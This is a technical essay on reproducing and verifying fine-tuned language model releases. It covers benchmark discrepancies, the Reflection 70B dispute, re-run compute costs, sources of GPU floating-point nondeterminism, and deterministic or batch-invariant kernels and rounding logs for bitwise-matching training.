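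Scores also vary when the weights are identical. DeepSeek reported 55.5 on AIME 2024 for its 7-billion-weight model, while Hugging Face measured 50.8 for the same file in one table and 51.3 in another. For DeepSeek's largest distilled model, DeepSeek reported 70.0 and Hugging Face measured 63.0. AIME has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek did not specify how many answers per problem it sampled for each test. A verifier who found a five-point gap after retraining could not tell from the scores alone whether the training or the measurement caused it.

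Open-R1's own model would be a much better candidate for a re-run than DeepSeek's. The dataset, training code and logs are public, and the model card gives the seed, the batch size on each of eight GPUs, the learning-rate schedule and a list of library versions. However, the listed versions of TRL and Transformers are development builds ending in "dev0". Developers keep the same version number through many changes to the code, so it doesn't identify the code the team ran. A commit hash for each library would have identified it.

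### Reflection 70B

The data and code for Reflection 70B came out only after people had begun to doubt the model. Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced it on September 5, 2024, calling it the best open model in the world. According to the model card, *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, the dataset and a training report would be released the following week.

Outside tests soon contradicted the announcement. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Reflection 70B scored the same as Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and well below Llama 3.1 70B, its supposed base, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024). Shumer replied that the uploaded weights were a mix of several models, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). A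 new upload still did worse than the version testers had accessed through a private connection.

In early October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published weights, data, training scripts and evaluation code. Chaudhary blamed a bug in the original evaluation code for some inflated scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the scores before and after the correction:

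| Test | Claimed at launch | Chaudhary's corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval | 90.13 | 87.63 |

These are new measurements of a model, not the result of repeating its training. Summiz Holo's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, a machine-written summary of Shumer's post-mortem, says that he did attempt a re-run, training a model from scratch with Chaudhary's dataset and scripts, and that it scored significantly below the launch figures. The Decoder likewise quotes Shumer as admitting that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported."

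The re-run was good evidence against the announced scores, but Shumer apparently compared only scores. Shumer would have needed to compare the weights to test whether Chaudhary's file came from Chaudhary's data. A Reddit user also raised the possibility that Chaudhary had used the intervening month to train a new model that fitted his explanation. A re-run in October can't rule this out, because a model trained on the published data in late September would pass it too. If the team had published hashes of the weights and data at launch, outsiders could at least have checked that neither had changed since.

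### Data and runs that outsiders cannot repeat

The Open-R1 team could generate substitute data because anyone can download R1. Many publishers instead use text from a closed model, and once its owner withdraws that model, nobody can generate a substitute from it. Reflection's training set was entirely synthetic and custom-made, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024), so outsiders could not repeat the training until Chaudhary released the stored text.

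Human preference data is also hard to reproduce. DPO needs a judgment of which of two answers is better. Some publishers get these judgments from an AI model, but others ask people, who would not always make the same choices if asked again. The conversations may also contain private information. If a publisher withholds the pairs for that reason, an exact re-run is impossible even with the complete code.

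Some datasets are public but gated, so a verifier needs permission to download them from the publisher, whose claim is the one being checked. Others disappear after a copyright complaint or when an account closes. If a hash of the dataset was published, a verifier can use it to confirm that a copy kept by someone else is intact.

Merging adds another complication. Some developers average the weights of several fine-tuned checkpoints, which they call a model soup. If the released weights are

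$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_k\theta_k,$$

a verifier needs the proportions $w_i$ and the recipe for each checkpoint $\theta_i$. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, an open model from 2025 with 3 billion weights, ended with such a step. Its developers averaged several preference-trained checkpoints and then mixed the result with an earlier checkpoint in a ratio of 9 to 1. When the ingredients are public, the verifier can check the merge itself in minutes and then re-run whichever ingredient is in doubt. Without them, every ingredient needs its own re-run before there is anything to compare.

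Publishers also train several times and release the best result. For Tülu 3, Ai2 tried different seeds and averaged the weights of the resulting models to make "soups". For the 8-billion-parameter model, the default seed, 42, gave an average score of 59.9, and the best soup gave 60.2. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that Ai2 released the best single run at each size. Choi and colleagues found two model cards in which publishers reported choosing the best of three seeds, and many other publishers may do so without mentioning it.

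Comparing scores is biased against an honest publisher who releases the best of several runs. Suppose the publisher trained with three seeds and released the best, and a verifier repeats the recipe with a fresh seed. All four runs are draws from the same distribution, so, ignoring ties, the verifier's run has a three in four chance of scoring below the published one. The shortfall can be large. When Choi and colleagues trained a hallucination detector 59 times with one recipe, about one run in five fell short of their performance threshold, and several were close to guessing.

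Comparing weights avoids this bias. If the hardware and software also match, the verifier needs only the released run's seed and can ignore the discarded runs.

### What a re-run costs

For an ordinary fine-tune, computing is seldom the main obstacle. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens, counting repeated passes. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about four more. A model with 8 billion weights and 500 million tokens therefore needs

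$$6 \times (8\times10^9) \times (5\times10^8) = 2.4\times10^{19}$$

operations. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can sustain perhaps $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second in training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed the run takes 60,000 seconds, or about 17 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, this costs about $33.

Many fine-tunes are smaller still. The imaginary one in the manifest has 40,000 conversations, or 20 million tokens at 500 tokens each. LoRA needs only about four operations per weight per token, since it computes no gradients for the base weights. At the same speed, one run would take about 27 minutes, and running all 24 combinations of mask, schedule and seed would take about 11 hours. Short examples and small batches use a GPU less efficiently, so the runs might take a few times longer, but a single researcher could still run the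 search.

The Open-R1 model is a larger case. If its 350,000 examples average 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, five passes make 8.75 billion tokens. The rule then gives about 255 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's training command turns on gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by computing some intermediate values twice. This raises the factor from 6 to about 8 and the total to 340 GPU-hours, or not quite two days on the eight GPUs the team used.

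The rule ignores attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones. Attention needs more computation per token as the text gets longer, and for a typical model with 8 billion weights it increases the total by roughly half when every sequence is 32,768 tokens long. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so $N$ should count only those. Memory can matter more than speed. Full fine-tuning with AdamW commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for 8 billion weights, which is more than an 80-gigabyte H100 holds. Preparing the data also takes time. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, training on 500 million tokens took 10 to 11 hours on one older GPU, and splitting the text into tokens took another 1.5 to 6 hours.

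The estimate fails for reinforcement learning because the model writes its own training text, often many answers to each prompt, so the size of the dataset no longer determines the number of tokens. For example, 40,000 prompts with 16 answers of 4,000 tokens each produce 2.56 billion tokens. Training on them would take about 85 GPU-hours by the rule, and generating them would take another 142 if each GPU produced 5,000 tokens per second. Generation takes longer because it is usually limited by how fast the GPU can read its memory rather than by arithmetic. Answers also vary greatly in length, and some GPUs may sit idle until the longest one is finished. Partly to control this, NVIDIA's instructions for repeating DeepScaleR, a public reinforcement-learning recipe, raise the maximum length in three stages, from 8,000 to 16,000 to 24,000 tokens.

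Few outsiders could pay to re-run the most expensive fine-tunes. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* puts the GPU cost of the three-week final training run for the company's larger model at just under $450,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would be up to 225,000 GPU-hours. Repeating the reinforcement learning exactly would also require reproducing the text that the model generated during training, because a rounding difference that changes one word of one answer also changes the data for the next update.

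## Why GPU arithmetic changes the weights

A verifier can fill in every line of the manifest and still get different weights, because GPUs round the result of nearly every operation and do not always add numbers in the same order.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. The bfloat16 format, common in fine-tuning, keeps eight significant digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The exact sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. Therefore

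$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, \qquad\text{but}\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.$$

Floating-point addition is commutative but not associative, so regrouping a sum of three or more numbers can change the result, although swapping the two numbers in a single addition never does.

GPUs usually add in 32-bit precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order at first changes only about the eighth decimal digit. Programs then round many of these sums to bfloat16. Rounding usually removes the difference, but if the two sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the rounded values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart.

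Training consists largely of long sums. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The gradient of a weight matrix $W$ is a sum over every token in the batch,

$$\nabla W = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^{\top},$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at its output. With 32 conversations of 500 tokens, as in the manifest, each entry of $\nabla W$ has 16,000 terms. A GPU divides such a sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, draw the order of the additions as a tree. Adding $n$ numbers takes $n-1$ additions whatever the tree's shape, but only equivalent trees guarantee the same bits.

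### Differences between two runs on one machine

Most operations in a language model add numbers in a fixed order as long as the machine, software and matrix sizes stay the same. The best-known exception is the backward pass of attention, which computes attention's gradients during training.

Attention compares a "query" from each token with "keys" from other tokens and uses the result to mix their "values". *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, divides the backward pass. Each processor takes a section of the keys and values and can compute their gradients alone. The gradient for a query, however, needs contributions from every section, so many processors add to the same place in memory. They use atomic additions, which ensure that no contribution is lost but do not fix the order. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification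 Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the order depends on factors such as which threads are waiting for memory, the clock speed and the chip's temperature. If a cell starts at zero, adding two contributions gives the same sum in either order, but the sum of three or more may vary with the order. Some programs for the backward pass of normalization layers also use atomic additions.

Automatic tuning is another cause. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, and developers often give it adjustable settings, such as the size of the tiles it cuts a matrix into. An autotuner times several versions of the kernel and keeps the fastest. Yang and colleagues point out that these versions are mathematically equivalent but don't necessarily produce the same bits. If two versions are almost equally fast, a small fluctuation in timing can make the autotuner pick a different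 one in a new run. Some settings, such as how far ahead the kernel loads its data, are harmless because they don't affect the order of the additions.

### Differences that appear with other hardware or another layout

A program without these two causes can be deterministic and still produce different bits on another type of GPU. A verifier can tell which problem is present by running the training twice on one machine. If the hashes of the two results differ, the program is not deterministic. If they match each other but not the published file's hash, the cause must be the hardware, the layout, the software or the claim itself.

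**Split sums.** Matrix multiplication libraries choose a kernel according to the sizes of the matrices. Some kernels use split-K, which cuts each long sum into parts, gives the parts to different groups of threads and adds up the results. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that both the use of split-K and the number of parts depend on the matrix sizes. A verifier who puts four examples on each GPU instead of two may therefore group the additions differently, even with the same global batch. Split-K results vary between two identical runs only if the kernel combines the parts atomically. According to Qiang and colleagues, large training batches usually keep the whole GPU busy without split-K.

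A new library version can also change which kernel runs. Even a driver update can change the resulting bits, since the driver sometimes does the last stage of kernel compilation.

A fused multiply-add computes $a \times b + c$ in one instruction and rounds once. Hardware can also use separate multiply and add instructions, each of which rounds its result. With three significant decimal digits, the fused instruction gives 0.0088 for $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$. The separate instructions give 0.01, because the product 5.6088 is rounded to 5.61 before the subtraction. Which form is used depends on the compiler, and it differs between compilers for different hardware.

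Below about $10^{-38}$, 32-bit numbers lose precision gradually, and some hardware replaces them with zero to save time. Apple's GPUs do this, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep the small values by default. AdamW can produce such numbers because it squares gradients, and a gradient of $10^{-20}$ becomes $10^{-40}$. In that case the constant $\epsilon$ in the update makes the difference negligible, so this hardware difference probably matters less than the other causes.

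**Tensor cores**, the units in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of matrices, do most of the arithmetic in training. NVIDIA does not fully document them. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes the company's manual: "accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified". Researchers have therefore reconstructed the arithmetic from experiments. On the A100, a GPU of the Ampere generation, a tensor core adds eight products to a running total at once. It shifts all of them to the scale of the largest, cuts off the digits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains. Badash and colleagues recovered the same kind of pipeline for Ampere in *Hawkeye* (2026).

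The digits that the hardware cuts off can depend on details that the final numbers don't show. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that an older GPU, the V100, could add tiny products to 2.25 and return either $2.25 + 2^{-22}$ or exactly 2.25, depending on which exponent it used to write 2.25. They compared eleven tensor cores by the width of the window, the number of products in a block and the rounding rule, among other features. The arithmetic differs among Ampere and the later Ada and Hopper generations, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A verifier with an H100 (Hopper) therefore can't expect to match a run on an A100 (Ampere) just by installing the same software. NVIDIA GPUs also approximate exponentials and square roots with lookup tables that vary by generation.

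When several GPUs share a batch, they add up their gradients. In a common method, the ring, each GPU adds its own gradient to a partial sum and passes the result to the next GPU. To keep all the GPUs busy, the software cuts the list of gradients into pieces and starts each piece at a different GPU. Suppose three GPUs hold the values 256, 1 and 1 and add in bfloat16. A piece that starts at the first GPU gives 256, and a piece that starts at the second gives 258. Changing the number of GPUs changes the pieces and the order of addition. Adding in a tree can avoid this, but *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's communication library builds trees only between machines and uses a chain within each one.

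**Random generators.** The dropout masks a seed produces depend on the platform. On an NVIDIA GPU, they also depend on how the program divides the work, because this affects which random number goes to which position. The resulting difference is far larger than a rounding error, and Donaghy and colleagues note that two runs with different draws diverge immediately.

| Cause | Two runs on one machine | Another type of GPU | Another number of GPUs or batch per GPU |
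|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Automatic tuning | Can differ if each run repeats the timing | Can differ | Can differ |
| Split sums | Same, unless the kernel combines the parts atomically | Can differ | Can differ |
| Fused multiply-add | Same | Can differ, mainly between manufacturers | Same if the kernel is the same |
| Numbers near zero | Same | Can differ, mainly between manufacturers | Same |
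| Tensor cores and lookup tables | Same | Differ between many generations | Same if the kernel is the same |
| Communication | Normally the same | Can differ | Can differ |
| Random generators | Same with the same seed | Can differ | Can differ |

### Which conditions have to be equal

Cankaya tested how many of these conditions matter for inference, meaning the use of a finished model. The experiments ran two common inference programs on NVIDIA GPUs without any special settings for determinism. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the following were the same:

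- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, including their number format
- the way the model was divided among GPUs
- the software versions and kernels
- the number of sequences in each batch

Two A100 cards from different cloud providers gave the same bits, even though they connect to their machines differently. The results depended on the number of other sequences in the batch, not their content. Placing successive layers on different GPUs also made no difference, since it only moves finished results from one GPU to the next. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100, but going from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. The only true randomness came from certain kernels for compressed models, which used atomic additions.

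Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Its results matched those of four types of GPU bit for bit on the tested blocks of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. In principle, a verifier without the right GPU can therefore reproduce its rounding, though far more slowly.

These results cover only the forward pass, in which the model computes its output. Training also runs a backward pass and communicates gradients, and Cankaya warns that both steps can introduce atomic additions. A verifier with the same hardware, software and layout can therefore expect an exact match for the first logged loss, which the program computes before any backward pass, but later losses may differ.

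### How a last-bit difference grows

With the simplest optimizer, a small difference $d_t$ between the weights of two runs changes in one step to approximately

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t + r_t.$$

$H_t$ is the curvature of the loss, which determines how much the gradient changes when the weights change. $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $r_t$ is the new rounding difference from step $t$. The difference from earlier steps shrinks in some directions and grows in others. If it grows by 1% per step, it is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. With a tenth of the learning rate and the same curvature, it grows by 0.1% per step and is 2.7 times larger after 1,000 steps.

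AdamW can enlarge a difference much faster. At the first step it divides each gradient by approximately the gradient's own size, so each weight moves up or down by about $\eta$ unless its gradient is close to $\epsilon$ or below. If the large positive and negative terms that add up to a gradient almost cancel, rounding can decide the gradient's sign. The two copies of that weight are then about $2\eta$ apart after one step. AdamW's running averages also carry a difference into later steps. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, found that small changes to these averages had about as much effect as changes to the weights.

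*A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) isolates rounding as a cause of different training results. The researchers fixed every seed and introduced a factor that would have no effect in exact arithmetic. Different factors led to different final accuracies, but factors that differed only by a power of two, which causes no rounding in binary, gave the same accuracy.

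The most detailed measurement of growth comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), whose authors trained the same model with 1 billion weights from scratch several times, with the same seed, code and settings. They measured the distance between two runs relative to the overall size of the weights:

| Point in training | Relative distance between runs with the same seed |
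|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.0000025 |
| Step 100 | 0.019 |
| Step 69,369 (end) | 1.34 |

The weights of two runs with different seeds ended 1.42 apart, and those of runs with the same seed ended almost as far apart. Moving a run to another machine with the same type of GPU made almost no difference over the first 100 steps. The logged loss, printed to four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26, well after the weights did.

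How much a difference grows also depends on when in training it enters. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 77 million weights from scratch, changed saved checkpoints by about one part in 100,000, and continued training the original and changed versions on the same data. When the change was made at step 2,000, the two models' most likely next tokens differed in about 27% of cases after another 1,000 steps. When it was made at step 4,000, they differed in 1–1.5% of cases. The average loss differed by at most 0.06 in either case, so a similar loss curve is weak evidence that two runs did not diverge.

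Reducing rounding error may not bring the re-run's weights closer to the original's. In an image classifier trained from scratch, Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between runs with and without a small initial change followed nearly the same path whatever the size of that change, and did not grow exponentially. For training from scratch, then, higher precision may help little unless it removes the difference completely.

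### What is known about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate and fewer steps than training from scratch, and re-runs stay closer together. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also reports repeated fine-tunes of a 1-billion-weight model, with supervised training followed by DPO. Two runs with the same seed ended 6.40 apart, which is 19% of the 34.3 between runs with different seeds. (These are absolute distances, unlike those in the table.) In training from scratch, the share was 94%. Changing how the GPUs divided the optimizer's data and the weights during supervised training raised the average distance to 8.97, although the training data and settings were the same.

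The authors also repeated a published fine-tune, Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. Their first attempt started from the weights named in the model card, and its supervised stage ended 4,955 away from Ai2's released model. Their own runs with different seeds were only 42.6 apart. They compared the weights and found that Ai2 had started from another branch of the same repository. The supervised stage ended 15.6 away when they started from that branch. Next they repeated only the DPO stage, starting from Ai2's supervised model with Ai2's seed, and ended 1.72 away from the release. Two identical DPO runs on their own machines differed by 1.67, so Ai2's different hardware and software had added almost nothing to the distance.

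Rounding can still matter at a low learning rate, because a low rate shrinks the update as well as the error. In the DPO stage, which had a learning rate of only 2.5e-6, changing the seed moved the weights by about 3.05, while identical runs differed by 1.67, or 55% as much. Much of that 1.67 could come from rounding the finished weights to bfloat16. Spread over about 1.5 billion weights, it is a typical difference of 0.00004 per weight, which is less than the gap between neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02.

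Small distances can still matter for individual answers. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports repeating two fine-tunes of a prompt classifier with the same seeds and ordinary kernels. The repeated full fine-tune gave exactly the same probabilities on all 1,709 test examples, but the repeated LoRA fine-tune gave a different answer on 132 of them (7.7%). One re-run of each cannot show that LoRA is generally less stable, but it does show that training fewer weights doesn't guarantee the same answers. Kwok and colleagues found little or no relation in fine-tuned language models between the distance separating two sets of weights and how much the loss rises along the line between them, so distance alone is a poor guide to how differently two models behave.

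These fine-tuning results cover only the end of each run. The step-by-step measurements all come from training from scratch, and none of the fine-tuning experiments isolates the effect of switching GPU generations. A verifier with different hardware therefore has little basis for predicting how far an honest re-run will drift.

The drift can be avoided on matching hardware. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) used deterministic settings to repeat 2,100 steps of LoRA training on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. They restarted from checkpoints that held the weights, the optimizer's averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.

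## Making the re-run match bit for bit

Xia, Xu and Wang could repeat their LoRA training exactly only because both the original run and the replay used deterministic settings. With ordinary settings, the order of the atomic additions in the original run is not recorded, so nobody can repeat it. A verifier who turns on determinism afterward will get the same weights in every re-run, but almost certainly not the published ones. A publisher who wants outsiders to get a bitwise match therefore has to use deterministic settings in the original run.

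### The same hardware and software

PyTorch has no single switch for determinism. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe the settings that verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, applies to its training code. A supervised fine-tune needs the same ones:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Seeds for all random number generators | Repeats the shuffling, the dropout and the adapter's starting values |
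| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Makes PyTorch use deterministic versions of its operations. If none exists, the run stops, or continues with a warning under the option `warn_only` |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` | Fixes the scratch memory of NVIDIA's matrix library, which can otherwise affect the order of additions |
| cuDNN benchmarking off | Stops another NVIDIA library from timing several kernels and keeping the fastest |
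| `FLASH_ATTENTION_DETERMINISTIC` | Replaces the atomic additions in attention's backward pass with additions in a fixed order |
| `PYTHONHASHSEED` | Fixes Python's hash values, which can affect the order in which a program goes through a collection. It has no effect once Python has started |

The PyTorch switch controls only PyTorch's own operations, so attention needs a separate setting. verl uses the `warn_only` option, so a run can finish in "deterministic" mode even if some of its operations were not deterministic. A verifier should look for warnings about these operations in the publisher's log. The publisher can check more directly by running the first few dozen steps twice and comparing the hashes.

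Determinism adds little overhead for most operations. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the published overheads of many systems and lists only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for large training runs. The main exception is the backward pass of attention, where Qiang and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 37.9% with FlashAttention-3.

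FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode loses speed because the GPU's processors must add their contributions to each query's gradient in a fixed order, which makes some wait for others. Suppose four processors each hold a section of the keys and all begin with query block 0. They finish computing at about the same time but must add one after another, so the last one waits for the other three. Qiang and colleagues instead start processor 0 on block 0, processor 1 on block 1, and so on. Each processor then moves on to the next block and returns to block 0 after the last. No two processors work on the same block at once, and the order of additions is still fixed. For example, block 2 always receives contributions from processors 2, 1, 0 and 3, in that order.

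The waste is greater in language models, where each token attends only to earlier ones, which removes nearly half of the work. Let $n$ be the number of processors, $m$ the number of attention heads (the parallel copies of attention in a layer), $c$ the time to compute one block and $r$ the time to add its result. In the paper's simplified model, the total time falls from about

$$m\,n\,(c+r) + (n-1)\,r \qquad\text{to}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,(n+1)\,(c+r)$$

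with the best schedule, or by roughly half. The measured gains are smaller because processors take time to signal each other and the more complex schedule can run out of fast memory. New schedules made the backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast and whole layers of language models 2–10% faster. If the largest loss and the largest gain occurred in the same configuration, deterministic attention would run at about 80% of the ordinary speed.

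Changing the schedule also changes the order of the additions. FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode and the new schedule can each reproduce their own results, but their results will generally differ from each other. The verifier therefore needs to know which attention library and version the publisher used, and a model card that says only "deterministic" does not provide this.

At least one leading lab has made its whole training system deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic kernels for pre-training, post-training and inference, "with minimal performance overhead". NVIDIA's matrix library chooses kernels by unpublished rules, so DeepSeek wrote a replacement, according to Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek also avoided split sums wherever a kernel could do without them. It says it wanted determinism for debugging and stability. Outsiders would still need the data and the training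 code to repeat a run.

These settings make a re-run match only if it divides the work among GPUs the same way the original run did. When Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model twice on two GPUs, every bit matched, but on four GPUs the loss differed from that of the two-GPU runs. The difference was larger in a 4-bit number format than in bfloat16. Even before training, going from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in the 4-bit format as in bfloat16.

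### Reinforcement-learning fine-tunes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer makes the better ones more likely. A rounding difference can change the answers the model writes.

To choose a token, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and finds which token's share of that interval contains it. Suppose one machine gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.6000 and another gives it 0.6001. A draw of 0.60005 then produces "yes" only on the second machine. If this happened once in 10,000 tokens, about 39% of 5,000-token answers would contain at least one changed token. After a changed token, the model continues from different text, so the finished answer may get a different score, which would change the next update.

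In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through a 30-billion-weight Qwen model twice, changing a single number at the input of the first layer by the smallest possible amount in one of the two runs. The log-probabilities of the tokens that followed differed between the runs by 69–91% as much as they did between two unmodified programs with different settings. A verifier therefore gains little by making the arithmetic almost the same.

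Reinforcement learning normally uses both of the programs in that comparison. An inference engine such as vLLM writes the answers, and a separate trainer recomputes the probabilities to get the gradient. With ordinary software, the two disagreed on 88.2% of tokens during the 300-step training run that Zhu and colleagues studied, and the model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. With the two programs in exact agreement, the score reached 36.7%. The researchers ran each version only once, so part of the gap could be chance, but they traced the collapse to a growing mismatch. Publishers therefore have a reason to want exact arithmetic even if nobody plans to check their model.

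**Batch-invariant kernels.** An inference engine batches whatever requests are waiting, so the batch size, and with it the order of the additions, depends on timing. According to Hatta, Thinking Machines Lab identified this in September 2025 as the main reason the same prompt can get different answers even without random sampling. The company made each kernel divide its sums the same way regardless of batch size. For example, an attention kernel can always cut the keys into pieces of the same length, instead of into as many pieces as would keep the GPU busy. With these kernels, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model gave identical output 1,000 times.

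A deterministic kernel is not necessarily batch-invariant. Rhyner and colleagues put 32 questions to the same model in PyTorch's deterministic mode. Repeating the questions one at a time gave the same answers. Asking them in groups of four changed three answers, and doing so with the model split across four GPUs changed seven. Long texts don't remove the problem. Cankaya found that batch size stopped mattering when a model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, but still mattered when it generated text.

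Fixed divisions are slow when the batch is small because they leave parts of the GPU idle. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two attention kernels for generating text. One keeps a whole sequence on a single processor, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to fill the GPU. The other spreads a sequence over a small group of processors that can exchange data quickly. *Detent* (2026) keeps existing kernels but prevents the current batch from affecting which one the engine selects, and reports nearly normal speed.

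**Tree-based kernels** also give the same bits when the number of GPUs changes. They add in a balanced tree, such as

$$\big((a+b)+(c+d)\big)+\big((e+f)+(g+h)\big).$$

With two GPUs, each computes one half of the tree. With four, each computes one pair, and the GPUs then combine the pairs in the same way. This requires every GPU's share to be a complete branch of the tree and prevents the communication library from using its own, faster method of adding. Zhu and colleagues tested a system in which both programs follow the same order and the inference engine doesn't divide the model among GPUs. A training step took 7.3 to 10.9 times as long as with ordinary software.

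Unimatch, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, removes the need for an agreed order of addition between GPUs by splitting matrices by columns. Suppose two GPUs share a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. If they split it by rows, each gets a partial sum for every output, and they have to add their partial sums together. Splitting by columns gives each GPU 2,048 complete outputs, which can be joined without any addition. It also roughly doubles the data that the GPUs exchange, but they can do most of the exchange while computing.

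When a sum cannot be reorganized in this way, Unimatch converts its terms to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total does not overflow. All GPUs must use the same scale for the conversion, and they need it before any of them has every term. For attention, Unimatch computes the scale from the block of 128 keys around the query's own position, which is available in every configuration. A training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with ordinary software. The inference engine and the trainer matched on all 16.6 billion tokens of the 300-step run.

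Unimatch alone is not enough for an exact re-run, because its guarantee covers only the probabilities. The backward pass of attention still uses FlashAttention-3's kernel, so the gradients depend on how the trainer divides long sequences among GPUs. A verifier would have to divide them the same way and also make the backward pass deterministic.

| Method | What may change without changing the bits | Reported cost |
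|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | Other requests in the batch | About 61.5% (Hatta) |
| The same kernels in SGLang, an inference engine | Other requests in the batch | About 34% (Hatta) |
| Tree-based kernels | Batch, and number of GPUs that share a matrix | 22–63% more time (Rhyner and colleagues) |
| Unimatch | Batch and division among GPUs, for probabilities only | Between 2% less and 4% more time per training step (Zhu and colleagues) |
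| verl's full-determinism mode | Timing of requests | 10–30% of throughput, more with a reward model (Hu and colleagues) |

The first four rows concern arithmetic. A complete re-run also has to send the same requests to the same servers with the same random numbers, and verl's full-determinism mode handles this. It combines vLLM's batch-invariant kernels with the PyTorch settings above and gives every request a unique priority, so that processing order does not depend on arrival order. It also restarts the random number generator for each request, using the base seed plus the server's number as the seed, so a verifier should use as many servers as the publisher did. If a reward model scores the answers, verl sends it one answer at a time, which can reduce throughput far more than the usual 10–30%.

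The mode does not work for agents that use tools over several turns. A web search or program call takes a different amount of time in each run, so the model's next request arrives at a different time. Hu and colleagues recommend the mode only for debugging, regression tests and research, and advise against it in production. A publisher who follows this advice will not have used the mode for the released model. Another reinforcement-learning framework, slime, has a comparable mode. According to Hatta, the SGLang team worked with slime's developers to make whole training runs reproducible.

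A publisher can also save the answers and their scores. The verifier then trains on the saved text, as in a supervised fine-tune, so a rounding difference can no longer change the data. Even the 16.6 billion tokens of the Unimatch run would take up about 66 gigabytes at four bytes each. The verifier would still have to regenerate at least a sample of the answers, because a publisher could insert text that the model never wrote.

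### Copying the trainer's rounding on another GPU

The settings so far do not help a verifier whose GPU rounds differently from the publisher's. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solve this problem with a log of rounding decisions. It works as follows for a model with 32-bit weights:

1. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision. Two types of GPU then differ only in the last few of the 64 bits.
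2. After each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, the trainer rounds the result to 32 bits. This usually removes the difference.
3. If a result lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, the trainer logs whether it rounded up or down. Otherwise, it logs "ignore".
4. The auditor repeats the training in 64-bit precision on another GPU and follows the logged direction wherever there is one.

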